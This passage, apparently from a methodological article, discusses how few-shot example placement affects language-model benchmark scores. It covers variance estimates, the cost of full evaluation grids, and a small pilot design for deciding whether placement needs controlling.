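In the earlier calculation from Cobbina and Zhou's AG News scores, the interaction and noise add up to 335.0, which gives a variance of 335.0 ÷ 27 = 12.4 squared points. The standard error of a difference between two models is then 5.0 points with one placement and 2.5 with four. If noise accounts for about a fifth of the 335.0, even an unlimited number of questions would only reduce the one-placement standard error to 4.4 points. These numbers depend heavily on Qwen 1.5B and Cohere 32B, so they are an illustration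 and not a general estimate.

It is usually better to treat placement as a fixed effect and report results for each placement, because there are only a few and developers choose among them deliberately. Sets of examples and wordings are natural candidates for random effects, because an evaluator tests a few of the many possible ones and wants to generalize to the rest.

#### Later work

A later paper, *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025), estimates how many rewordings of a prompt an evaluator has to sample for a reliable result. It treats each score as a random draw from all the rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning, and it found substantial sensitivity to rewording even in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SCORE, a set of robustness tests now in the harness, repeats a benchmark with different prompts and different orders of the answer options. EleutherAI also added a version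 that varies the randomness of the model's output.

Two of the most relevant studies from 2026 ran full grids of conditions instead of estimating missing results. Wang and colleagues varied placement along with several other changes to the prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski tested 1,182 combinations of model, task and condition, including some in which GPT 5.4 received its examples as a multi-turn conversation.

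### The cost, and whether capable models still need this

The running example needs 4 × 3 × 5 × 500 = 30,000 requests, 15 times as many as a single run of each model. Running one placement a second time with one set of examples for each model adds 2,000. The total is still small next to the 703,000 requests that Çelebi and Penczynski sent in two weeks.

Most of those requests come from testing every item with all five sets of examples. A smaller design randomly assigns each item one set and uses that set with every model and placement. This needs only 6,000 requests, and every comparison between placements still uses the same items and examples. But it measures the effect of each set less precisely, because each set is tested on only 100 items.

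There is a serious argument that controlling for placement is unnecessary. RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes few-shot prompts as part of an older kind of evaluation, dating from models that had no chat training and couldn't handle a question without examples. Many current tests give a model a task and some tools but no examples, so there is nothing to place. Where examples remain, changes in presentation seem to have little effect on a capable model with a detailed prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski added irrelevant text to their codebooks, equal in length to the useful explanations they had also tried, and found no significant effect on GPT 5.4. They advise researchers to spend their time on better definitions and examples instead of presentation.

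That is good advice for most people writing a prompt, and an evaluator with a poor codebook should fix it first. But their main experiments kept the instructions and examples together in the system message, so the results don't show what happens when the examples move. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 26-point loss is a reason not to assume that a capable model is unaffected by placement, even if the unusual ending of that prompt explains part of the loss.

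A small pilot can usually show whether a full evaluation is worthwhile. The evaluator runs 200 development items with the examples in the system message, the same 200 with the examples in the user message or the chat history, and the first prompt again to measure noise. That takes 600 requests for each model. If none of the 200 answers changes between the placements, the true share of answers that change is probably below 1.5%, and accuracy can't change by more than that share. The evaluator can then use one placement and report the pilot. If many more answers change between the placements than in the repeated run, the full evaluation is worth running.

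The pilot may also show whether the prompt is well specified. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that stable answers are a sign that it is, and that answers that change with the presentation are a sign that something is missing. Changing answers are the more informative sign, because a model can be stable and still be wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered False to every BoolQ question in some of Halil and colleagues' tests, and a model that did this in every placement would look stable, so an evaluator also has to check accuracy.

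Some comparisons need the full design regardless of the pilot result for one model. If two models score within 2 or 3 points of each other, small placement effects in opposite directions could reverse their order, and 200 items are too few to rule that out. More testing is also worthwhile for small models and for tasks where the examples contain information missing from the instructions.
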